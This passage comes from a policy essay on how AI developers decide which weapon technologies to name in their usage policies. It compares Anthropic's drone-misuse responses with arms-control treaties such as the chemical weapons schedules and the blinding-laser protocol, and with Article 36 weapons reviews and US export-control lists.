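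### Which signals counted

Observed misuse seems to have mattered most. Anthropic published a threat report in March 2025 and added a section on computer attacks to its policy later that year. It published another report in September 2026 and within weeks announced new wording on all three kinds of misuse it said it had observed. For CBRN weapons, however, concern about what models might enable led to thresholds and safeguards, and the clause came afterward.

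Rising test scores were probably a secondary factor in the drone case. Anthropic chose to test models on drone software partly because its investigators had already caught people using models for that purpose. The scores then gave the company a reason to expect the problem to grow, since stronger models generally did better. No model could reliably do the hardest drone tasks, so the tests can still measure further progress.

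Public events are the hardest signal to assess. The company also justified the drone tests by citing the importance of drones in current wars, which was public knowledge. But those wars had been going on for years before it wrote the new clause, so they can't explain the timing by themselves.

Anthropic hasn't said how it weighs these signals together, including how many attempts it must see, how serious they must be, or how much a model must help before it adds a classifier or a policy clause for a kind of misuse. It promises to update its usage policy as risks evolve or as it learns about unanticipated ones, but it could keep that promise with almost any list of weapons.

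Outsiders also mainly see the cases in which Anthropic acted. If its investigators had found three attempts to build a laser weapon and decided that was too few to justify naming the technology, outsiders wouldn't know. The record is good evidence that observed misuse can be enough for a technology to be named, but we can't learn from it how often Anthropic sees misuse and leaves its rules unchanged.

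### Space and undersea warfare

Anthropic has already suggested space and undersea warfare as areas to look at next. It notes that better software for sensing and reacting to the surroundings is valuable there as well as in drones, and that models could cause "geopolitical disruption" in both fields if they become more inventive researchers. It describes listing such possibilities, and developing tests to give early warning of them, as a crucial area of its future work.

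Anthropic reports no misuse in either field, so this goes beyond acting on the first signs of misuse. Waiting for those signs would probably be a mistake, because a test may be the earliest signal that a developer gets for technologies like these. The most likely users are states with navies or space programmes, and a state can run its own models where no American company will see the requests. Anthropic quotes its chief executive's warning that the most dangerous model may be one that China trains in secret for its armed forces.

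Like Meta's tests for newly identified catastrophic outcomes, such a test doesn't block any customers, and the developer can drop it if the danger turns out to be remote. But it gives early warning only if somebody has decided what result should cause alarm, and Anthropic hasn't said what score in undersea warfare would lead it to build a classifier.

### Finding what the company looks for

A developer that uses the misuse it detects to decide which technologies to name will find the most misuse in the areas it monitors most closely. Once Anthropic has a weapons classifier and a specialist to review difficult cases, it will find more weapons cases, and these will seem to confirm that it needed the category.

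News coverage can make this worse. A company can hardly ignore a headline like Tom's Hardware's *Russian freelancers use Claude to program autonomous combat drone swarm*. An attempt to improve an obscure naval sensor would be much less likely to make headlines, even if it mattered more.

The order of events in 2026 counts against the simplest version of this criticism. Anthropic advertised for a conventional weapons specialist before it published its September findings, and Trevithick's article was about those findings, so at least some of the headlines followed the company's own discoveries.

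The problem of where to look is more serious. Anthropic has partly addressed it by making the new specialist responsible for every class of weapon, and by naming fields in which it has reported no misuse. But this is a lot for one person who must also write the policy, build evaluations and answer urgent questions from colleagues. A company that relied on early signals would need to search samples of its traffic for many kinds of weapon, including those that have never caused it trouble, because a lack of cases might otherwise mean only that nobody had looked.

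### A list that keeps growing

Early naming could also produce more categories than anyone can maintain. By Rijo's count, Anthropic's universal prohibitions grew from 14 sections to 15 in November 2026. Its seven broad kinds of high-risk use became 11 areas for advice and decisions, plus six kinds of physical action. The downloadable policy is now 17 pages long.

Some of this growth is only reorganisation. The additional section, on deceptive campaigns, mostly gathers rules that Anthropic had scattered across its sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The company also removes rules, and in 2026 it dropped its blanket ban on personalised campaign targeting and took automated journalism off the high-risk list. Even the weapons clause has narrowed in one respect, since it now prohibits selling or transferring weapons illegally, whereas the 2024 version prohibited marketing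 or distributing them at all.

These are changes of wording, though, which are easy to make. Anthropic has so far avoided building many expensive safeguards by treating conventional weapons as a single category. Drones have their own wording in the policy and their own tests, but share a policy owner with guns and missiles. If a new kind of weapon appears, the company can add examples and training data to an existing system instead of starting another. The drawback is that a broad category may hide a gap. A classifier that works well on drone software could be poor at recognising work on satellites, and an average error rate for "weapons" wouldn't reveal it.

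### Deciding for others while selling to armies

Anthropic also supplies the US armed forces. During its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic promised to help ensure a smooth transition "for our troops, and for American military operations". Since at least June 2024, its usage policy has allowed contracts that adjust the restrictions for certain government customers, if Anthropic judges the remaining safeguards adequate. So Anthropic decides both what counts as weapons misuse and which governments get different terms.

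*Anthropic's prospectus* (Overton, 2026), written for the research and campaign group Action on Armed Violence, argues that the company's prospectus exposes the limits of AI safeguards and human oversight in warfare. A supplier to one side in a rivalry may also be quicker to notice the other side's weapons work. Anthropic's September report on its military tests repeatedly warns about China and recommends protecting democracies' advantage in computer chips. Following that advice would also hold back some of the company's competitors.

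Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the best evidence on the other side. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic was willing to accept serious consequences to keep a restriction on an important customer. This is evidence that it acts independently once it has set a limit, but not that it looks equally carefully for misuse by friends and rivals.

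Military ties can also be useful, since people who have designed weapons are better at recognising weapons work that a customer presents as civilian. Anthropic's advertisement asks for this experience. Removing everyone with a connection to the armed forces would leave less competent people in charge of the category.

A published criterion would do more to limit the effect of mixed motives. For example, Anthropic could promise to review any kind of weapon once its investigators had found two unrelated customers getting substantial help with it, and to publish its decision. Two may be the wrong number, but a published threshold would let outsiders ask why a weapon that met it had no category, and compare the answer with the company's list of customers.

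## The view that rules should ban purposes and not list technologies

A developer that lists technologies in its misuse policy has to keep adding to the list, whether it waits for a potential catastrophe or acts on the first signs of misuse. Supporters of banning purposes want to avoid this. A rule against helping people build weapons already covers weapons nobody has invented yet, so the developer doesn't have to notice each new one and write a clause about it.

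OpenAI's one-line weapons ban prohibits a purpose and doesn't list technologies. Diplomats used the same idea in treaties half a century earlier, and the record of those treaties mostly supports the claim that a ban on purposes doesn't go out of date. But the states that wrote the most complete such ban, on chemical weapons, also included a list of chemicals.

### The general purpose criterion

A general purpose criterion is a treaty rule that bans agents or devices based on their purpose, whether or not they are on a list. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has one in Article I. States promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The article names no diseases and covers microbes designed on a computer as fully as natural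 ones.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose. Under Article II, every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention". A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that don't depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control.

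The drafters needed a rule like this because of chemicals such as chlorine. Armies attacked with chlorine in the First World War, so a treaty that left it out would have permitted a known weapon. But it is also an ingredient in many commercial products, so an outright ban would have been unworkable. Article II allows a waterworks to use chlorine but prohibits putting it in artillery shells.

Because it is easy to lie about intentions, the convention also requires the types and quantities of a chemical to be consistent with the permitted purpose. *Fundamental Provisions*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), describes this as an objective element that protects against abuse of the test of intent. If a company says it is making pesticide but holds a hundred times what it could sell, inspectors don't need to know its directors' intentions to see that the quantity is inconsistent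 with that purpose.

The two treaties ban purposes only within a broad class of materials, so a weapon outside that class needs another rule. A laser, for example, isn't a chemical weapon, however cruel its effects, because it doesn't harm people through a chemical's action on life processes. A ban on helping anyone to cause any harm would have no such limit, but it would barely help a reviewer decide a difficult request. A ban on "weapons development" is broader than the treaties' bans but narrower than a ban on helping with any harm.

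### Novichok and the chemical schedules

The Chemical Weapons Convention also has an annex with three lists of chemicals, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic chemicals known to have been used as warfare agents, along with some of their key ingredients. According to Article II, the schedules identify chemicals "for the application of verification measures", which means declarations and inspections. They don't define what is illegal. Inspectors can't visit every site that handles something toxic, and the schedules help them decide where to go.

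Novichok is the common name for a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists reportedly developed during the Cold War. The CWC schedules did not name them in 1997, and states did not change the schedules for the next 23 years. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) recounts how states eventually added them. Kelle, a senior policy officer at the OPCW until 2019, writes that the organisation's scientific advisers considered rumours about the agents in 2011, when nobody had information that could confirm them.

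On 4 March 2018, somebody used one of these agents to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The same chemical killed a person in nearby Amesbury that summer. On 13 March, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated in the use of chemical weapons. Russia called the accusations "unfounded".

Britain could make this accusation even though the agent was not on any of the convention's schedules. Under Article II, a toxic chemical that someone uses to poison people is a chemical weapon, so the convention needed no amendment. If it had banned only the scheduled chemicals, Britain would first have had to argue about whether the convention applied. This is very good evidence that rules should ban purposes rather than list technologies.

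States then updated the schedules anyway. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment in October 2018, and Russia submitted a rival one the next month. The Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals* reports that Russia objected to the joint proposal but changed its position after other states agreed to list further chemicals it had suggested. The member states adopted both sets of changes on 27 November 2019, which entered into force on 7 June 2020.

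In August 2020, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another nerve agent from the same group. The agent was not on any of the schedules, even the one that states had just expanded, but the general purpose criterion covered this agent too. Kelle concludes that no list will be complete, even though some of the new entries cover whole families of related chemicals.

### What listing added

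The agents were already illegal as weapons, but the toxicologist Alastair Hay, quoted in The Wire after the decision, gave the practical reason for spending two years adding them to a schedule: OPCW "can now keep tabs on these chemicals". OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) sets out what governments would have to do from 7 June.

| Activity | Nerve agent on no schedule | Nerve agent on Schedule 1 |
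|---|---|---|
| Making or using it as a weapon | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Protective or medical research | Allowed if types and quantities fit the purpose | Allowed, but only at a few kinds of facility that the state must declare |
| Reporting | None as a scheduled chemical | Yearly declarations of past and planned activity; 180 days' notice of a new facility |
| Inspection | None as a scheduled chemical | An initial inspection of each new facility, then further ones chosen partly by risk |
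| Transfer to another member state | No notice as a scheduled chemical | The states must notify and declare it |

Every row except the top one changes. In May 2020, a defence laboratory could legally study one of these agents to develop an antidote without declaring it under Schedule 1. In July, the same work was still legal, but the laboratory's government had to report it. Listing the agents mostly affected people with legitimate reasons to handle them, by making their work visible. Undeclared activity then became suspicious in itself, and inspectors could record a missing declaration without having to prove intent.

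Listing also helped laboratories identify the agents. The OPCW added data on some of the new chemicals to its reference database, as its scientific advisers had recommended. Because the convention requires governments to regulate scheduled chemicals at home, each government had to check whether its laws needed to change.

None of this established who poisoned Navalny. In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states used the convention's clarification procedure to put questions to Russia, which replied with a long set of documents that, in Kelle's account, did not address them. The next month, 55 states repeated the request. They could then have demanded a challenge inspection, the convention's most intrusive tool, whether or not the agent was on a schedule, but at the time Kelle was writing they had apparently decided against it. They lacked the political will, and perhaps any confidence that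 an inspection would find something.

The purpose rule has also adapted to new kinds of user. The states that negotiated the convention were mainly thinking about wars between countries, and the text doesn't mention terrorists. Within three months of the attacks of September 2001, members set up a working group on terrorism without having to amend the treaty. Kelle now wants them to affirm explicitly that the criterion goes beyond war between states, which suggests that even a rule this broad can benefit from occasional clarification.

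### Blinding lasers, a ban that names the weapon

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adopted in 1980, is a framework to which states add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon they agree to restrict. It has no general purpose criterion. Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, is the main example of an early ban. States adopted it on 13 October 1995, and it entered into force on 30 July 1998. According to Doswald-Beck (1996), *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, this was the first time since 1868 that states had prohibited a weapon before anyone used it on the battlefield.

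Doswald-Beck was deputy head of the legal division of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which had campaigned for the ban. When Sweden and Switzerland first raised the subject in 1986, most governments thought blinding lasers were science fiction. The ICRC held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Governments took the matter more seriously in 1995 because a Chinese company had offered a portable laser at an arms fair, with a leaflet advertising that it could injure enemy soldiers' eyes, and the US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away.

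The United States had opposed any protocol on blinding laser weapons. In January 1995, its delegate argued that the difficulties a protocol would create for legitimate lasers outweighed any humanitarian benefit, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. The United States reversed its position in September, after pressure from members of Congress and a report by Human Rights Watch. The Pentagon also ended the Army's rifle-mounted laser programme.

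The ICRC originally wanted a ban by purpose. Its draft opened with "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have covered any device. Several governments said they could accept a ban on blinding people with lasers but not one on blinding weapons in general. A later draft, which prohibited using any laser beam to blind, also failed. Britain warned that it would have to restrict ordinary range-finding lasers, because soldiers who blinded someone by accident might face war crimes charges. Germany replied that the concern should be for potential victims, not potential war criminals.

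International law already had a general rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, but the ICRC's experts disagreed on whether it made blinding lasers illegal, and most of them recommended a specific rule. This is a problem for people who want to rely on purpose alone. Even when almost everyone accepts a broad principle, they may still disagree about whether it bans a particular weapon, especially if some of them want to have that weapon.

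The states agreed on a definition that combines a technology with a purpose. lagen.nu's *CCW Protocol (IV) on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reproduces the text, which prohibits using laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind the naked eye or an eye with ordinary glasses or contact lenses. The protocol defines blindness as permanent if it is seriously disabling, can't be corrected, and has no prospect of recovery. Seriously disabling means vision worse than 20/200, so that a person can't see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200.

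Much of the negotiation concerned the word "specifically". The American delegation said it covered a laser with several functions if one of them was to blind people. France understood it to mean "exclusively", which would have exempted any weapon with a second use. The ICRC persuaded the delegates to put the American meaning into the text, so the protocol applies whether blinding is the weapon's "sole combat function" or one of several.

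This definition leaves out most directed-energy weapons. The protocol allows lasers that burn through drones or missiles, or that damage cameras or satellite sensors, unless their makers also designed them to blind people. The definition also excludes lasers that only dazzle people temporarily, because the blindness must be permanent, and microwave weapons, because they aren't lasers. States must take all feasible precautions to avoid blinding people with other laser systems, but the ban does not cover blindness as a side effect of legitimate use. Doswald-Beck argues that this exception can't excuse aiming a laser at someone's binoculars, because the beam would pass through them to the person's eyes.

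The protocol prohibits use and transfer but not production. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, and four objected that this would require verification, which they had no time to negotiate. The chemical treaty's drafters had accepted lists and inspectors so that they could control production.

### Reviewing weapons that are on no list

Someone has to apply a purpose rule to each new weapon. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions gives this task to states. A state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether its use would break international law in some or all circumstances. The reviewer can reject the weapon or attach conditions, such as keeping it under direct human control. Because the duty applies to any new weapon, means or method, states don't need a list of technologies to know when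 a review is due.

People still have to decide what counts as new. Buchan (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* that an existing weapon becomes new when it undergoes a material change. Changing defensive software so that it pursues attackers into their own networks would therefore require another legal review, but making an AI-enabled drone lighter to save fuel would not. Buchan also regards attacking with swarms of AI-enabled drones as a method of warfare that states must review, so on that reading a state that has approved a single drone has not yet approved its use in a swarm.

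The review also covers more than the weapon itself. A means of warfare includes equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack, so Buchan would review software that suggests targets, even if a person makes the final decision. Navigation software would be exempt. A developer could use much the same distinction to decide which parts of a weapons project its own ban covers.

Article 36 has worked poorly in practice. More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but Buchan cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews. The United States, which is not a party, reviews weapons as a matter of policy. Governments tend to keep the results secret, so outsiders can't tell how rigorous the reviews are. Some states had proposed an international body to judge new weapons, but the idea did not get widespread support, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal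 Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. ICRC's *Article 36 of Additional Protocol I* quotes a commentary under which other parties can at least ask a state about its review procedures.

AI makes the reviewer's job harder. Test results may show that a system usually distinguishes soldiers from civilians, but its developers can't always explain why, and a system that continues to learn may behave differently after the review. Buchan thinks reviewers should impose strict conditions when technical experts can't resolve these concerns, and reject the weapon if conditions aren't enough.

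### Autonomous weapons after the November 2026 conference

States have spent years discussing whether autonomous weapons need their own protocol. The ICRC's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* describes them as weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. This definition depends on how a weapon operates, so it could include a drone, a ship or a gun turret.

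The Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that earlier in the week, a clear majority had supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night, the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" at around two in the morning. Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by half past three. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without deciding whether it would be binding.

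News reports emphasised different parts of this outcome. KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, focused on the talks continuing for two more years without binding commitments, while the Reuters report in Chronicle.lu, *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), focused on the target date. The reports are compatible, but a target date means little if any participant can block the result. Løvold, who writes for the organisation Lex International and clearly wanted a treaty, concludes that states will have to pursue one elsewhere.

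One dispute at the conference bears on purpose rules. Under an earlier draft, the new instrument would mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law and add new rules only "where necessary". Existing law does apply to autonomous weapons, as does the duty to review them, but a government that wants no new limits can always say that the general rules are sufficient. A company can do the same with a general weapons ban, and it may be hard to tell whether the company trusts the ban or just wants to avoid writing specific rules.

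The states have also struggled to define the weapon. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) report that critics find the American definition broad enough to include naval mines, while other definitions require such extreme autonomy that they exclude most weapons in use. They propose extra oversight of military systems that rely on modern AI to help select targets or apply force, with or without a human supervisor. They argue that oversight should depend on a system's technical behaviour, "not system intent".

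This is a good objection to judging armies by their intentions, because a badly tested weapon can kill the wrong people by accident. It is weaker against a misuse policy, because whether an order for drone software counts as misuse depends largely on what the customer plans to do with it. But Simmons-Edler and colleagues are right that behaviour is easier to check than intent, and an AI developer has to check millions of requests.

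### Inferring purpose from a request

A purpose clause authorizes a developer to act immediately on any weapon. If a customer asked for help with a new kind of weapon, the developer could refuse and close the account under the existing rule. Anthropic did much the same with drone weapons before its usage policy mentioned drones.

A ban on purposes is hard to apply because it can be difficult to recognise a weapon. Two customers might ask, in the same words, for software to keep twenty drones in formation over rough ground, one to search for missing hikers and the other to carry out an attack. Kelle describes a similar problem with chemicals. A chemist can compare a molecule with the treaty's schedules, but this is impractical for many of the officials who have to apply the treaty, and the comparison can't show what someone intends to do with an unlisted molecule.

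The chemical treaty's test of types and quantities offers a partial solution. A reviewer can check whether the help a customer wants fits the customer's stated purpose. For example, a company that maps farmland needs its drones to avoid obstacles but has little reason to want them to collide with a moving vehicle. Because the reviewer examines the work itself, this check doesn't depend entirely on the customer's honesty. But quantity is a much weaker clue with software than with chemicals, because one copy of a program can run on any number of drones.

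A developer also sees only the part of a project that a customer brings to the model. An engineer might develop navigation software for a delivery company and later sell it to an arms manufacturer. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that the gap between civilian and military uses of AI is unusually small. The customer's purpose may be innocent at the time of the request and change afterwards, and no classifier could have detected that change when it checked the request.

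The treaties also start from a different default. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its purpose is a permitted one. Developers' weapons bans generally allow customers to ask for almost anything unless something suggests a harmful purpose. A company could adopt the convention's default for a narrow field, as Anthropic roughly did when it blocked most biology requests and then admitted vetted professionals. To do the same for everything that might become part of a weapon, it would have to question anyone who wanted help with motors, cameras or radio.

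The company would need a list of fields dangerous enough to justify reversing the default. Training a classifier also requires a list in practice, because the people who prepare its examples have to imagine particular weapons and the innocent projects that resemble them. The classifier might well miss a weapon they hadn't imagined, even if the written rule covered it. It is hard to say how often this would happen, because developers have published little about how accurately their classifiers or reviewers judge purpose.

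A ban on purposes also requires agreement about which purposes are bad. Agreement is easier under the biological and chemical weapons treaties, because their members have renounced these weapons altogether. Most conventional weapons are legal, and armies buy them openly. A developer that prohibits "weapons development" for the public but supplies the armed forces needs exceptions, and people will argue about the exceptions instead of the list of technologies, as they did over OpenAI's part in the Pentagon's drone-swarm trial.

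### What a company can learn from treaties

A developer can change its rules without anyone else's consent, so it is responsible if they stay vague for years. The long night in Geneva shows how a few governments, including Russia, can hold up the rest, but we can't infer much from it about how quickly a company could write a clause on autonomous weapons.

In other respects, a company is weaker than a treaty organisation. Members of the OPCW have accepted a legal duty to admit its inspectors to declared sites, but an AI developer can't enter a customer's workshop. Customers owe the developer only what they agreed to in the terms of service, and those who dislike the rules can switch to a competitor or an open-weight model.

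The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer parallel, because it has a purpose rule but no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a huge secret weapons programme anyway, which Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged in 1992. The programme was plainly illegal under Article I, so the wording was not at fault. A developer should expect that its own ban, however clear, may have no effect on a customer who intends to break it and whom nobody is watching.

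But an AI developer hears from its customers before the weapon exists, a chance treaty inspectors rarely get. It can ask what the software is for and refuse to help until the customer gives a convincing explanation, whereas Britain and its partners had to send their questions to Russia and wait. Protocol IV controls the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their production, while an AI company has its best chance to intervene during design and almost none once somebody uses the weapon.

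The chemical schedules are probably the most useful model. Under a general ban, honest people know what they must not do, but a drone engineer still doesn't know when to register, what evidence to provide or whom to ask for access. Chemists who work with a listed agent know that they have to declare it. A developer could publish a similar list for a few technologies, tell customers that work in these fields may require verification, and state clearly that leaving a weapon off the list doesn't make it acceptable. Otherwise, customers could mistake the list for the whole ban.

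Article 36 suggests a way to keep looking for weapons that belong on such a list. A developer could review its weapons rules whenever a new model gained a materially different ability, such as directing many drones instead of one, and ask which uses of that ability the rules should prohibit or restrict. States' experience shows that a duty like this easily lapses when each state reviews its own weapons in secret. A company would be more likely to keep up its reviews if it announced each one in advance and published the result, even when it changed nothing.

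## The view that governments should set the categories

A developer that bans weapons by purpose still has to decide which fields to watch closely. On the fourth view, it should take its hazard categories from government lists instead of inventing its own. Governments have been making similar decisions for decades. Export-control officials list the missiles, lasers and chemicals that need a licence to leave the country, and lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have begun to name the AI risks that developers must assess.

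Meta already relies partly on categories set by government. Its Llama 4 policy refers to the ITAR export rules, which include a weapons list of 21 categories that officials keep revising without any work from Meta.

### What a government knows and can do

A government can learn what a foreign army is building from satellites, intercepted messages and informants, while a developer sees what its own customers type. Under Section 1758 of the US Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which deals with emerging technologies, officials must use classified information, reviews of foreign investments and the advice of a committee. At least half of that committee's members should hold security clearances, according to the text on FindLaw. OpenAI dropped its thresholds for nuclear weapons partly because it lacked access to this kind of information.

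Governments also have stronger powers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses dual-use exports, can check a foreign buyer before approving a sale, check again after the goods arrive, and investigate people who break the rules. A legal rule would also bind every AI company in the country, so customers couldn't escape it by switching from one to another.

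Another argument for this view is legitimacy. A decision to vet laser engineers but not sonar engineers affects people's livelihoods. Voters can remove a government that decides badly. Section 1758 also requires a period for public comment, while Anthropic and OpenAI can choose whom to consult.

These advantages are somewhat smaller in practice. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that BIS did not give officials from the defence, energy and state departments ready access to all the information about licence applications, which sits in several separate systems. A developer would have even less access, because it would see the published list but not the intelligence behind it. It couldn't tell whether officials had left a weapon out because they thought it harmless or because they hadn't got round to it.

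### How officials build export lists

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, founded in 1996, that coordinates controls on conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Experts discuss proposals during the year, and a plenary meeting, normally in December, adopts changes to the control lists by consensus, so every member, including Russia, has a veto. The lists have no legal force in a member state until that state writes them into its own rules.

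The Missile Technology Control Regime, which seven industrial states set up in 1987, uses numerical thresholds. Its strictest category covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The founders based these figures on the weight of a crude nuclear warhead and the distances in a small theatre of war. An exporter can check a missile against them without judging anyone's intentions. But they are a poor guide to other kinds of harm. For example, the small explosive drones common in Ukraine carry a few kilograms over much shorter distances.

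The US Munitions List, which the State Department maintains under ITAR, covers military articles and related technical data and services. The department can amend it without foreign consent. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, a 2025 rule, removed items that no longer warranted control, added others and clarified some entries. According to the Federal Register (2025), officials assess ground robots by the same criteria as any other military vehicle, because how a vehicle moves and who steers it are irrelevant. Officials can also put an unlisted article in a temporary category until they amend the proper one.

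BIS maintains the Commerce Control List, which sorts dual-use goods and less sensitive military items into ten categories, such as electronics and lasers. Ordinary commercial products generally need no licence unless the exporter is sending them to a prohibited user or for a prohibited use, such as a missile programme. These "catch-all" rules work much like the general purpose criterion in the chemical weapons treaty, and BIS relies on them while also maintaining some of the longest lists in government.

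For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for sending advanced AI chips to overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use, because officials think they pose less of a threat. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the measure as an end-use control. Companies must investigate their customers, including who owns them, which is more than most AI developers ask of someone opening an account.

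### Section 1758 and the search for emerging technologies

Section 1758 is the closest thing in American law to a procedure for promotion. It requires a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify "emerging and foundational technologies". A technology qualifies if it is "essential to the national security of the United States" and isn't already among the critical technologies that certain other laws cover. Officials must take into account:

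- how far other countries have developed the technology;
- what controls might do to its development in the United States;
- how well controls would limit its spread abroad.

Once officials identify a technology, the Commerce Department must at least require a licence for exports to embargoed countries, with some exceptions. The State Department must also propose the technology to the relevant international regime. If the regime hasn't added it within three years, the responsible agency may decide whether to keep an American control. The advisory committee has to consider technologies that people may develop over the next five or ten years.

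None of OpenAI's five criteria covers the last two considerations on the list: whether a new category would stop anyone, and how much legitimate work it would block. Developers could usefully adopt both.

The test of what is "essential" is much vaguer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to ease path to export controls on critical technologies* points out that the Act defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational" and does not explain how to tell them apart. BIS asked the public for help with the definitions. It now calls both kinds "Section 1758 technologies".

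The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Division* lists 46 items that the United States has controlled under the section in line with an international regime, the first in May 2019 and the latest in December 2024. The total makes the process look busier than it was, since 24 of the items are chemical precursors that the bureau added on a single day in June 2020. Four more are marine toxins. The rest include software for designing genetic sequences, some post-quantum cryptography, suborbital craft and machines that make peptides.

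The United States has used the section without an international agreement only once, in January 2020, when it controlled software for training neural networks to analyse geospatial images. It then sought a matching control at Wassenaar, failed to get consensus, and let its own control expire in January 2023.

Critics complained about the pace early on. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises Congress, published a report called *Unfinished Business*. According to South China Morning Post's *US ‘may exacerbate national security risks’ with unclear China tech restrictions*, the commission found that the Commerce Department had been very slow to produce the list. The law firm Torres Trade Law noted that BIS had not identified any foundational technologies almost four years after the Act.

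Staffing is part of the explanation. GAO found that the side of BIS that handles licences and writes the rules had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, although its work had grown considerably. BIS had also sent Congress ten reports on section 1758, about three fewer than the Act's schedule of one every 180 days implies. In July 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) whether BIS was still sending representatives to Wassenaar and the missile regime. Warren is a prominent opponent of the administration, and her letter relies partly on press reports, but it also cites an average licence processing time of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023.

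The process continued in June 2026, when BIS sent the White House a further rule based on section 1758, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026). Some of the delay also comes from consulting four departments, the public and foreign allies, which is part of what makes government lists attractive. A control that only one country imposes may reduce its own exporters' sales without keeping the technology from anybody.

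The White House published a very different list in August 2026. It names 14 critical and emerging technologies, including directed energy, space technologies, and "super intelligence" and autonomy. The list creates no licence requirements, which is probably why it can be so broad. A developer deciding where to look for new dangers would learn more from it than from the 46 controlled items.

### After consensus broke down

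Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made agreement at Wassenaar much harder, because Russia could block proposals that most other members supported. In the BIS record of section 1758 controls, the latest controls that came from Wassenaar date from August 2022. All five items since then came from the Australia Group, which coordinates controls on chemical and biological materials and doesn't include Russia.

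Governments responded by adopting matching controls at home. In September 2024, the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and some 3D printing technology, and offered easier terms to countries with equivalent rules. Several European states had already added such items to their national lists. In September 2025, the European Commission updated the EU's common list to include quantum technology, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips, although Wassenaar's members had failed to agree on some of these controls. The new list took effect that November.

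This is good evidence that a veto need not stop governments that want to act. But they took more than two years, and their lists diverged in the meantime. A developer that wants to follow "the government list" now has to choose which government's list to follow. An American company would presumably follow the US list, but it has customers in France, Japan and India. A Chinese developer that followed Beijing's list would be applying the same principle.

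### Swarms, satellites and lasers on the Munitions List

eCFR's *The United States Munitions List*, current to July 2026, has entries for all three candidate technologies.

| Technology | Category | Key words | What the entry covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone swarms | VIII, aircraft | "swarming capability"; drones that "interact with each other to avoid collisions, fly in formations"; "if weaponized, coordinate targeting" | Flight control and vehicle management systems, whether or not the drones carry weapons |
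| Counter-satellite weapons | XV, spacecraft | "anti-satellite or anti-spacecraft (e.g., kinetic, RF, laser, charged particle)" | Weapons that are themselves spacecraft |
| Directed-energy weapons | XVIII | "Degrade, destroy or cause mission-abort of a target"; "ocular disruption or blindness" | Lasers, particle beams and radio-frequency weapons, but not acoustic ones |

The swarm entry is surprisingly broad. It covers drones that operate without human input, avoid one another, fly in formation, and either adapt in real time to changes in their "operational/threat environment" or, if armed, coordinate their targeting. A rescue swarm that adjusts to the wind could arguably meet this definition, so a classifier based on this wording might block requests from its engineers.

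The counter-satellite entry is narrow by comparison. A ground-launched missile designed to destroy a satellite falls in the missile category, and a ground-based laser counts as a directed-energy weapon. A developer that copied only the spacecraft entry would miss both. The spacecraft category also controls craft designed to inspect other spacecraft or to service them by grappling or docking. The list treats repair craft as military articles, presumably because a craft that can grab a friendly satellite can also grab an enemy's.

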